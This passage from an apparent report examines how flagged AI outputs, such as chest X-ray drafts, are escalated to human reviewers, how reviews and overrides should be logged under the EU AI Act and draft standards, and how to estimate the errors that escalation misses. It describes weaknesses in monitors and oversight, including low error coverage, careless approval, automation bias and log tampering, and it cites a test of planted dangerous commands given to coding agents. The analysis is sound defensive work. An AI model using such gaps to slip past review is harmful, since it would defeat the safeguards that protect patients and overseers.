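share of errors corrected = share escalated × reviewer's catch rate among the escalated errors

If the trigger flags 80 of the 100 errors and she recognises 60% of those, the network corrects 48 and 52 remain. With the same two percentages, only 8 errors remained when she read every film and the check could stop errors without her. Overlap helps slightly here, because the errors the trigger flags are then the ones she finds easier to recognise. With the numbers in the table's third row, she would correct 55 and 45 would remain.

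Yu and colleagues define a rule's "error coverage" as the share of the model's errors that the rule escalates. In their river study, the rule with the highest error coverage escalated 93.2% of the errors, but it sent 74.8% of all days to review. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, the hospital's model produces 218 wrong drafts and the trigger flags 28 of them, an error coverage of only 13%. The other 190 would go uncorrected even if the radiologists made no mistakes.

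A change in the data can make this worse by weakening the rule that selects cases for review. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* argues that distribution shifts impair learning to defer, which depends on estimates of how accurate the model and the expert are. The paper proposes switching between deferral policies according to the system's uncertainty.

### Planted errors in software commands

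In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, the testers rejected 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%.

Those two rates put the combined catch rate between 89% and 100%. If the misses were independent, the testers would catch 13.6% of the commands that the check missed, and 9.5% of the dangerous commands would get past both, compared with 11% for the check alone. Independence is more plausible here than for X-rays. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers probably missed most of them because they weren't paying attention. Someone who approves prompts without reading them will miss easy and hard cases alike.

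On that assumption, prompting a person about every command would stop only another 1.5% of the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable argument for letting the check decide which commands people see. The argument would be much weaker if reviewers read carefully, because they could catch more of the 11% that the check misses, and they would never see those commands under escalation alone.

### People and models on unfamiliar cases

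Escalating unfamiliar cases makes sense if people do better on them than the model does. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this by training models on only part of the range of cases. Two models predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants after training on older ones, with the cut-off at age 25 or 26. A third picked a person's profession from five options after training on online biographies of at least 281 characters. The tests also included younger defendants and shorter biographies.

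The models were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than current AI systems. The people were crowdworkers with no special expertise. The table shows the crowdworkers' accuracy without help from the model.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
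| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models lost 7.5 to 13.4 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar cases, which narrowed their lead over people in all three tasks. People were more accurate than the model only on pretrial release, by 0.9 points, and that difference could be due to chance. Sending every short biography to these workers would have lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, even though the model was weaker on short biographies than on long ones.

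People also did about five points worse on the younger defendants. The people, unlike the models, had not trained on older defendants, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the drop. Younger defendants may simply be harder to predict. On biographies, people did better on the cases that were unfamiliar to the model, so cases that are difficult for a model are not necessarily difficult for people.

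The gap probably narrowed more in this experiment than it would under a typical shift, because the researchers chose the cut-offs, and one of five random starting points, to make the model's accuracy drop as much as possible.

#### Did people make the same mistakes as the model?

Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people gave the same answer as the model when it was wrong. On familiar pretrial cases, people matched its wrong answers about as often as its right ones. Given the accuracies in the table, this implies that they matched about 80% of both, and so were right on only about a fifth of the cases the model got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have been right on 61% of those cases.

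This overlap probably arises because the people and the model had the same seven facts about each defendant, such as age and prior arrests. Some defendants with a clean record break the terms of their release, and neither a person nor a model could identify them from those seven facts. Trust in the model can't explain the overlap, because the people in this group never saw its predictions.

The overlap was smaller on the unfamiliar pretrial cases. People's overall agreement with the model was about 10 points lower on these cases, which implies that they were right on roughly a third of the cases it got wrong. These shares are estimates from the published accuracies and agreement rates. People agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases in all six versions of the pretrial experiment and in some versions of the reoffending one. For biographies, the difference was mostly not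 significant.

Other groups saw the model's predictions while they decided. On unfamiliar pretrial cases and biographies, they generally agreed with wrong predictions more often than people who didn't see them. They were still more accurate on biographies overall, because the model was right much more often than they were. But no group beat the model alone on unfamiliar cases by a statistically significant margin in any task.

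Some participants could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. This didn't reduce their agreement with wrong predictions, but in the two tasks about defendants, they rated the AI's help as more useful than participants with fixed explanations did. A reviewer's opinion of a tool is therefore poor evidence that it helps her find errors.

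#### Do people trust the model less on unfamiliar cases?

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), they found that people relied on the model more for unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. The opposite happened with the defendants.

This may be because people who find a case hard have more reason to lean on the AI, even if the AI is no better equipped to judge it. People agreed with the model slightly more on short biographies than on long ones, and Liu and colleagues think the short texts may have given them too little to judge by. A general radiologist who rarely reads toddlers' films might likewise rely more on the AI's draft for those films, even though it deserves less weight there.

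More capable models also raise the standard for reviewers. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did much better on difficult written cases than physicians working without it. Those cases were difficult for physicians but may have resembled GPT-4's training data, so the result doesn't show who would do better on a case unfamiliar to the model.

### Telling reviewers that a case is unfamiliar

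A reviewer can be more sceptical of the AI on unfamiliar cases if she knows which ones they are. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements* with online experiments where people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. The best adjustment was larger for unfamiliar cases, but participants who saw both kinds adjusted them by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were 143% to 176% farther from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

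The researchers then added a warning when a case had values outside the usual range, which brought people's answers 35% closer to the best prediction on average. A message that endorsed familiar cases brought them 28% closer, and using both messages brought them 49% closer. In a further experiment, the messages also worked when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data.

This is useful evidence about how people respond to an OOD flag, but *Warnings and Endorsements* measured the distance from the best prediction, not the share of errors people caught. Its flags were also more reliable than the hospital's would be. Only 15% of the films the hospital's trigger flags on an ordinary day are OOD, so an "unfamiliar" label would usually be wrong. A warning that gives the patient's age would avoid that problem.

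Research on deferral often assumes a level of reviewer accuracy, as the studies by Chatrath and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Saketos and colleagues did. None of the three measured how accurately people judge the cases an OOD trigger sends them, which is the number the hospital most needs.

Researchers have a practical reason to make such assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues describe how, when review happens only after an AI agent has finished, researchers can test many escalation limits by replaying the agent's saved answers. Replaying takes almost no resources, but it can't show what a clinician would have decided if nobody recorded it.

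### The child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that people can correct an AI system's errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used government records to estimate the risk that a child would be reported again or placed outside the home. It combined these estimates into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

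The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for some inputs. A family with a long history in the records could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed a great deal.

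An OOD detector might not have caught this fault. Many families really have no history in the records, so a false zero can look ordinary.

#### What the staff did

Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, the two rates would have been similar.

The pattern was just as clear for the most serious cases, where the correct placement score was 18 or higher. Staff were about equally likely to investigate these cases whatever placement score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

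After the tool was introduced, the share of these high-risk cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. The tool had changed which families staff investigated, but they could still depart from its score when it was too low.

They were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. This may be partly because rejecting a mandatory investigation required a supervisor's approval, whereas investigating a low-scoring case did not.

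This is the reverse of the mammogram experiment, where readers coped better with false alarms than with missed cancers. One possible reason is that a hotline worker hears the caller describe what happened to the child even when the score is low, while a radiologist looking at an unmarked mammogram has no such prompt.

#### What the staff knew that the score did not reflect

Besides the score, staff had the call itself, which the tool did not use, and the county's records system, where they could look up the correct history even when the tool had received zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. New staff who have always had a score might not develop the same skill.

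Hotline staff could check the score against the county's records, which gave them a large advantage over the crowdworkers in the pretrial experiment, who had only the facts that the model had. The fault at the hotline affected the information behind the score but not the information staff saw, which is ideal for human review. If the county's records had been wrong, conditions would have been much less favourable, because staff would have seen the same errors when they checked the score.

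The tool showed only the score, without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs and compared them with the records. But staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the records.

#### How strong the evidence is

The study is more realistic than an experiment with planted errors because trained staff were making real decisions about children and the researchers didn't choose which scores to corrupt. But it is retrospective, so it can't show which feature of the hotline allowed staff to do so well.

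The study also doesn't show that staff recognised the scores as wrong. A worker who heard an alarming call might have ordered an investigation without giving the score much thought. That would protect the child, but it wouldn't alert the county to a fault that affected other cases.

The recalculated score can also be wrong, because it is only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. This provides some independent evidence, which suggests that staff were right to investigate many of the underestimated cases, but it doesn't cover the families that nobody visited.

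The hotline example is a reason for the hospital network to give radiologists more than the film and the AI's draft. The three-year-old's date of birth, her earlier films and the emergency doctor's notes could all reveal a problem that a model can't detect from the image alone. Leaving them off the review screen would save a few seconds per film but remove much of the radiologist's advantage over the automated check.

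## What should be logged about an escalation and an intervention?

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores at the Allegheny County hotline because they had the scores that staff saw and the data to recalculate them. With only the final decisions, they couldn't have distinguished a worker who resisted a wrong score from one who received a correct one. The hospital network needs a similar record of its escalated films, detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a decision months later.

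### A record for the three-year-old's film

The table shows an invented record for the girl's film. In this example, the review screen hides the AI's draft until the radiologist has entered her own reading.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Film 48213, a code computed from the image file, and the age and imaging view that the model received | Did the model get the right film and the right patient data? |
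| Versions | Model 4.2, trigger settings 7, review screen 3.1 | Did the problem start with an update? |
| Output | "No acute findings" | What would the ward have received without a review? |
| All scores | Confidence 96%, squared feature distance 400 | Would another signal or limit have worked better? |
| Trigger | Distance above its limit of 250; confidence above its minimum of 95% | Why did this film go to a person? |
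| Reviewer and authority | Radiologist R17, on call, free to reject a draft without a second signature | Was she qualified, and could she disagree? |
| What she saw | The film, the girl's age and an earlier film, then the draft | What could have influenced her? |
| Reading before the draft | Pneumonia, left lung | Did she find it by herself? |
| Reading after the draft | Pneumonia, left lung | Did the draft change her mind? |
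| Times | Flag 02:04:32, film opened 02:19:05, final report 02:22:12 | Was the delay in the queue or in the review? |
| Reason | Draft misses a finding | Did she correct an error or just the wording? |
| Final action | She rejects the draft and sends her own report to the emergency department | Which version took effect? |
| Outcome | Added nine days later: discharge diagnosis of pneumonia | Was she right? |

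The log should store the input values the model received. A link to the patient's record is not enough, because the record may differ from those values. At the hotline, such a link would have led investigators to a family's correct history, although the tool had calculated its score from zeros.

Images are too large to copy into every log entry, so the network can store a hash instead. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the archived film still produces the same hash a year later, it is the film the model analyzed. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that attaches hashes to the input and output of an AI system.

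**Versions.** The log should record the version of the distance limit as well as the version of the model. If the network raised its limit from 250 to 450 in March, the girl's film would have gone to a radiologist in February but not in April, even with the same model and the same score. For a language model, the log should also include the full prompt, any documents the software added to it, and the sampling settings, because these can change the answer even if the model stays the same.

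**The log should include the radiologist's readings from before and after she sees the AI's draft.** Suppose the draft and the final report both miss a pneumonia. The radiologist may have missed it herself, in which case a paediatric specialist might help, or she may have found it and changed her mind after reading the draft, which is automation bias. The final report looks the same in both cases. Everett and colleagues could count how often physicians improved or worsened their answers after seeing an AI's analysis only because they had recorded both versions.

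If a radiologist sees the AI's draft from the start, there is no independent first reading, and the log field for it should stay empty. Copying the final reading into that field would make it look as if the AI had never influenced any radiologist.

A screenshot is the simplest record of what was on the reviewer's screen, but it contains patient data and is hard to search. Storing the displayed values and the screen version takes less space and lets the network rebuild the view. Neither method shows what the radiologist looked at. The software can record that she opened the earlier film, but not whether she compared it with the new one.

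The log should record when the wait for review began, when the review started and when it ended. The girl's film waited 14 minutes and 33 seconds, and the review took 3 minutes and 7 seconds. Without the time the review started, an investigator would know only that the report took almost 18 minutes.

Timestamps also need a time zone. In much of Europe, the hour between two and three in the morning occurs twice on the night the clocks go back, so a film could appear to have been reviewed before it was flagged.

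The log should record the reason for each intervention and the reviewer's authority to make it. Without the reason, a corrected comma and a corrected diagnosis of pneumonia would look the same in the log. A radiologist on a night shift is unlikely to write a long explanation, so the screen could offer a short list of reasons (missed finding, false finding, wording, new clinical information) and room for a comment.

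A reviewer's authority to override the tool affects how to interpret their acceptance of its output. A hotline worker who went along with a mandatory investigation may have agreed with the tool, or may have wanted to avoid asking a supervisor for approval to override it.

**Outcome.** Someone has to fill in this field later, and for many patients there will be nothing to add. The field should then be marked "unknown". If the network assumed that a report was right because nobody complained, it would undercount its errors.

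### Watching the reviewers

This record also shows how fast the radiologist reads and how often she disagrees with the AI. A manager could use it to find a reviewer who approves every draft in four seconds, but also to pressure careful, slow ones. A long reading time doesn't prove care, because a film can stay open while the radiologist answers the telephone.

Logging can also change what reviewers decide, as Bernstein and colleagues found when they told radiologists that the AI's result would stay on file. Radiologists who expect a manager to question each disagreement with the AI may disagree less, which would make their review a weaker safeguard.

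A log that doesn't identify individual reviewers avoids this problem but loses information. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs, outputs, response times and costs. Developers could then trace what had happened when something went wrong, but the log identified only the customer organisation. Identifying individual users would have required new login and logging software and might have conflicted with data privacy.

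As a compromise, the network could record a code such as R17 and restrict access to the list that links codes to names. The quality team could look up a name when it investigates a patient's case, while managers would normally see figures for the whole department. The network would also need a clear rule about when it may use the log in disciplinary proceedings, because a code offers little protection if everyone knows who was on call that night.

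### Keeping the record intact

After a missed pneumonia, the hospital, the developer and the radiologist may all have reason to want the log changed. A common protection is an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. If the radiologist later corrects her reason, the correction becomes a new entry with its own time and author. The outcome that arrives nine days later is also added as a new entry.

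Hashes can make tampering visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing the girl's entry would break the link to the next film's entry. A person with full control of the system could still recompute every later hash. The network can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside organisation once a day. If someone then rewrites earlier entries, the recomputed hash won't match the outside copy.

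*Traccia* claims that its process guarantees a faithful record of the original interaction. Hashes alone can show only that an entry hasn't changed since the software created it. A false entry would still pass the hash check if the software had recorded the wrong film, or if a radiologist had ticked "earlier film consulted" without looking.

### The films that nobody reviewed

A log of only escalated films leaves out most errors, including 190 of the 218 wrong drafts on the ordinary day in the earlier example. The network should therefore store the input, versions, output and scores for all 10,000 films, and leave the review fields empty for films nobody reviewed.

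Suppose an AI clears the X-ray of a patient with a tumour behind his heart, and a CT scan finds the tumour a year later. If the log shows that the X-ray had a squared distance of 240, just below the limit of 250, a slightly stricter limit would have sent it to a radiologist. If the squared distance was 30, no reasonable limit would have done so, and the network needs another kind of trigger. Nobody can tell which case occurred unless the log includes the distance.

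Before adopting a new limit, the network can also use the scores to work out how many films that limit would have flagged last month. The scores also show that the check ran. If the log contains only flagged films, a film without an entry may have scored within the limit, or the detector may have crashed before scoring it.

A yes-or-no entry for each trigger would be enough only for the last of these comparisons. For the others, the log needs to include the numbers themselves, which the PIC/S draft for medicines factories requires only during testing.

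Storage is a weak reason to leave these films out of the log. If each record takes 5 kilobytes, 10,000 films a day add 50 megabytes, or about 18 gigabytes a year. Copying the images into the log would add 100 gigabytes a day if each film is 10 megabytes, but that is unnecessary because the hospital already keeps them in its image archive.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the log would contain health data on every patient instead of a few hundred a day. Replacing names with codes helps, but a three-year-old who had a chest X-ray at a particular hospital at two in the morning may still be easy to identify. Full anonymisation would make it impossible to add the outcome, since nobody could match the later CT scan to the X-ray. The network therefore has to keep a way to link the two and control who can use it.

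### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides logging and oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the model's developer is the provider and the hospital network is the deployer.

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must enable the recording of events that are relevant for three purposes:

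- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

Article 12 contains no list of fields for most systems. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, lists six "mandatory fields": the system's ID, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator ID and risk flags. These would be sensible entries for the hospital, but calling them "mandatory" goes beyond Article 12's text. The framework also flags logs that cover only a sample of cases or lack the version information needed to reproduce a result.

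The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces from a street camera in a police database. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 12 requires the log to identify a reviewer only in this case, and no equivalent minimum applies to a chest X-ray.

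Article 14 covers human oversight more generally. Its first paragraph, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The paper points out that keeping a log is a separate duty. People must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and *ComplianceAtlas* checks each of these abilities separately. At the hospital, a radiologist disregards a draft by leaving it unused, overrides it by replacing it, and reverses it by recalling a report that the ward has already received. If all three were logged as "rejected", readers couldn't tell a draft that she stopped from one that a doctor had already acted on.

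Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The log field for the reviewer and her authority would help the hospital show that it has done this. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use.

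#### How long to keep the logs

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, may set a different period for either group (for providers, see the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

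Logs kept for only six months would be gone before the patient with the tumour had a CT scan, which came after a year. The wording about the system's purpose suggests that a hospital should keep logs longer, but data protection law requires a reason for holding health data that long. The network could delete details it no longer needs, such as exact review times, and keep the input hash, versions, scores and decisions.

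The provider and the deployer may each hold only part of the record. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it may hold the scores, while the hospital's reporting software holds the radiologist's edits. Both sides could keep their logs for six months and still be unable to match them. A shared case number solves this, but they have to agree on it before logging starts.

The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically. If the radiologist writes her report in separate software, the AI system's log may not show that she rejected the draft. A hospital that wants to investigate interventions should keep records of them whether or not Articles 19 and 26 require it.

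#### When the duties apply

Both sets of duties start later than EU lawmakers originally planned. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. A chest X-ray model would normally belong to the second group, because EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess it.

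The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026. It gives delayed technical standards as one reason for the postponement. It also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements for a product if that product's own safety law already provides equivalent protection, so the exact logging duties for medical devices could still change.

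### The draft logging standards

The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and two drafts cover logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft, describes how to build logs for AI systems in general. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a European draft, connects logging to Article 12.

The ISO/IEC draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Outlier inputs fall under ordinary operation, while out-of-domain inputs and model drift fall under automated monitoring. The girl's film could therefore produce three linked entries, one because its feature distance is unusual, one because the model's documented domain excludes children, and one because the radiologist rejects the draft report.

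A log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself, but these contents are optional. The draft gives "user override event" as one example of an event code, so interventions are among the events that can be recorded. The documentation must explain and justify how the developer chose the events to log, and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. For the hospital, the safest response to a full log is to stop releasing reports automatically.

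*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's clause on what to log. The clause covers error messages and the steps taken after an error, including retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. These fields suit software that fails visibly. The model's draft report on the girl's film would produce no error message, because the model ran normally and gave a well-formed wrong answer. The log entry for her film therefore depends on the outlier trigger and the radiologist.

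An event-based log can also omit the films that weren't escalated. The ISO/IEC draft allows logging to be continuous, scheduled or conditional, for example when a threshold is violated. A hospital that logged only threshold violations would have no scores for the other 9,415 films. The draft says developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to store the basic fields for every case from the start.

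The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If a film sits in the queue until its time runs out, the missing review can therefore count as an event.

The draft also ties the level of traceability to the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs are kept long enough to identify the harm and attribute it. For a missed cancer, this would probably mean years. That is a much better basis for a retention period than the six-month minimum, but it may require hospitals to keep sensitive data on many healthy patients to investigate a few missed diagnoses.

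#### Neither standard is ready to rely on

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had entered its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. By November, the German project page for the ISO/IEC standard referred to a 2026 edition but still labelled the European version a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also listed a final draft.

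The European standard could be published sooner than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows an AI standard to skip its formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first version may contain known problems.

Even after publication, the standard won't have its full legal effect until the European Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

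Until then, organisations can use ISO/IEC 42001, a published standard for managing AI systems. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* reproduces guidance on it that suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system processed and any outputs outside its intended range. An output describing a heart wider than the chest would count as out of range, but a plausible wrong report such as the girl's would not.

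### Does the Act require a record of the human side?

Most AI logs record inputs, outputs, errors and model versions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people work with a high-risk AI system. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which a log of the system alone doesn't record.

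The paper proposes a minimum logging schema with six elements. The right-hand column below is one way to apply them to the girl's film.

| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | At 02:04:32, the trigger passes the decision from the software to a radiologist |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The manual calls the model a drafting aid, but the hospital releases some drafts unread |
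| Oversight checkpoints | The radiologist enters her own reading before the draft appears |
| Repair episodes | She rejects the false "no acute findings" and writes a correct report |
| Grounding signals (evidence of a shared understanding of the case) | The screen gives the girl's age, and the radiologist opens an earlier film |
| Final decision ownership | Radiologist R17 signs the report |

The element about roles is the most useful addition to the hospital's record. Nobody could tell from a single film that a "drafting aid" has become the author of final reports, so the network has to compare the documented role with what happens to thousands of drafts.

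The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. An ordinary log would contain the chatbot's answer, but it might not show whether any employee was supposed to check such answers or who was responsible for them. The examples make this gap easy to understand, but they don't test whether the schema reduces errors or improves investigations.

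Article 12 gives the legal argument some support because it requires logging that can record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. A chest model that was acceptable with careful review may become dangerous if radiologists approve every draft without looking, so a record of their reviews would be relevant to both purposes.

The wording of Article 12 is also strong evidence against the broader claim. It requires traceability of "the functioning of" the AI system, not of the people who use it. For remote biometric identification, lawmakers did require the log to identify reviewers, which suggests they didn't intend the same minimum for every high-risk system. The European draft standard also defines traceability under Article 12 narrowly, as the ability to verify that the system matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet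 that definition without any entry about the radiologist's first reading.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and that Article 14 is a stronger basis for demanding more. This position fits the text better. A record that can't show whether a person was able to understand and override an output isn't evidence that oversight was effective. But even a detailed record is only evidence. For example, a hospital doesn't meet its oversight duty just by recording that an exhausted radiologist had 300 films to read in an hour.

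Security guidance for AI systems is more explicit about the reviewer. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, for logs of security-critical actions that an AI system initiates. The logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. Under this rule, a coding agent's log would name the user who approved a dangerous command, but it wouldn't show whether the user had read the command.

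### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation 157 already requires cars that drive themselves on motorways to log handovers between the car and the driver. The log is kept by a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which helps investigators establish which of the two was in control. A separate event data recorder stores physical measurements, such as speed, from the seconds around a crash.

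The DSSAD must record when the automated system switches on or off, and how the driver switched it off, for example by pressing a button or turning the steering wheel. It must also record each transition demand and its cause, such as a planned exit, an unexpected event, a system failure or a driver who isn't available. Other entries include emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres, severe faults and detected collisions.

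Each entry has the type of event, the reason for it if there is one, the date, and a time accurate to within a second. If several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order. When a driver brakes in the same second as the car issues a demand to take over, the order shows whether the driver had already started to do so. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was running.

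The required list is short and contains no video or continuous location data, which limits storage needs and privacy risks. When the memory is full, the newest entries can replace the oldest. The data must survive a serious crash and be protected against manipulation. The driver can't activate the automated system unless the recorder is working. The hospital could adopt that last rule by letting the model release reports only while the log is available.

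The car's record is much less detailed than the one for the girl's film. It can show that the driver took the wheel 6 seconds after a demand, but not what the driver saw or why they turned left. That may be enough to settle who was in control, but understanding a radiologist's error requires her reading, the draft and the information on her screen.

Like a log of escalated films, the DSSAD's list of handovers omits the cases that the software missed. If the car's software misclassifies an obstacle as a shadow, the record may contain only the system's activation and the collision. To find out why the software missed the obstacle, investigators need the sensor data and the software's classifications, which the regulation doesn't require the DSSAD to keep.

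## How can logs show whether escalation works?

The hospital network can use its log to count the films that the trigger held back and the drafts that radiologists rejected. Neither count shows how many wrong reports still reached a ward. To estimate that number, the network has to check some of the cases that nobody questioned.

### What a low override rate means

A low override rate means that reviewers change or reject few of the outputs they see. This can happen because the AI is accurate or because reviewers approve outputs carelessly. Suppose radiologists at each of two hospitals review 1,000 flagged drafts and reject 20, all with good reason. Both hospitals have an override rate of 2%.

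| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts among the 1,000 | 22 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts that radiologists reject | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts that they approve | 2 | 80 |
| Errors to expect in a random audit of 200 approved drafts | 0 or 1 | about 16 |
| Seeded errors that they catch, out of 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Median review time | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |

(A seeded error is a known wrong output that the network places among real cases as a test.)

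*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, the catch rate for seeded faults and the review time. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. At Hospital B, that is 2% / 10%, or 20%. But the error rate has to come from a source other than those reviewers, such as later CT scans or an audit.

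*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, and requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. The audit is more useful, because a radiologist who approves drafts without looking at them can pick a reason from a list just as carelessly.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Radiologists who reject 10% of drafts may be catching errors, rewording sentences or replacing right answers with wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore advises reviewing individual cases alongside override rates. At the hospital, a second radiologist could read a sample of the disputed films without knowing which report came from the AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds a check on whether reviewers could change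 the outcome, since a rejection has little value if the ward has already acted on the draft.

Organisations can also assess their own oversight with a checklist, such as the one from EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has trained its reviewers and documented their role, and Hospital B might pass it.

### The errors that nobody looked for

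Suppose the trigger now escalates 500 of the day's 10,000 films, and radiologists find 100 wrong drafts among them. The escalation log then contains 100 known errors, all of which the trigger flagged, so a catch rate calculated from this log alone would be 100%.

This is an extreme case of verification bias, which arises when people check mainly the cases a test has flagged. The errors among the other 9,500 films are missing from the log because nobody looked for them.

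An audit sample can supply an estimate. The network picks 475 of the 9,500 released films at random, radiologists read them independently, and they find 4 wrong reports. Since the audit covered one released film in 20, each error it found stands for about 20:

errors missed ≈ 4 × 9,500 / 475 = 80

trigger's catch rate ≈ 100 / (100 + 80) = 56%

Simply adding the 4 audited errors to the 100 others would give 100 / 104, or 96%, which is almost as misleading as the original figure.

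Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests, because patients with a normal result rarely have a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the full group lowers the estimate to 57%.

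#### How uncertain the estimate is

The trigger's estimated catch rate of 56% is based on only four errors found in the audit. It would have been 63% with three errors and 50% with five. A 95% confidence interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 22 to about 203, so the catch rate could be from 33% to 82%. An audit four times as large that found 16 errors would narrow that range to about 43% to 69%.

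Cronin and Vickers show how unreliable a corrected estimate can be. In one published study of a cervical cancer test, 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study found no missed cancers and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed cancer would have reduced that figure to 70%. The network should therefore report the range alongside the estimate, particularly when the audit finds nothing.

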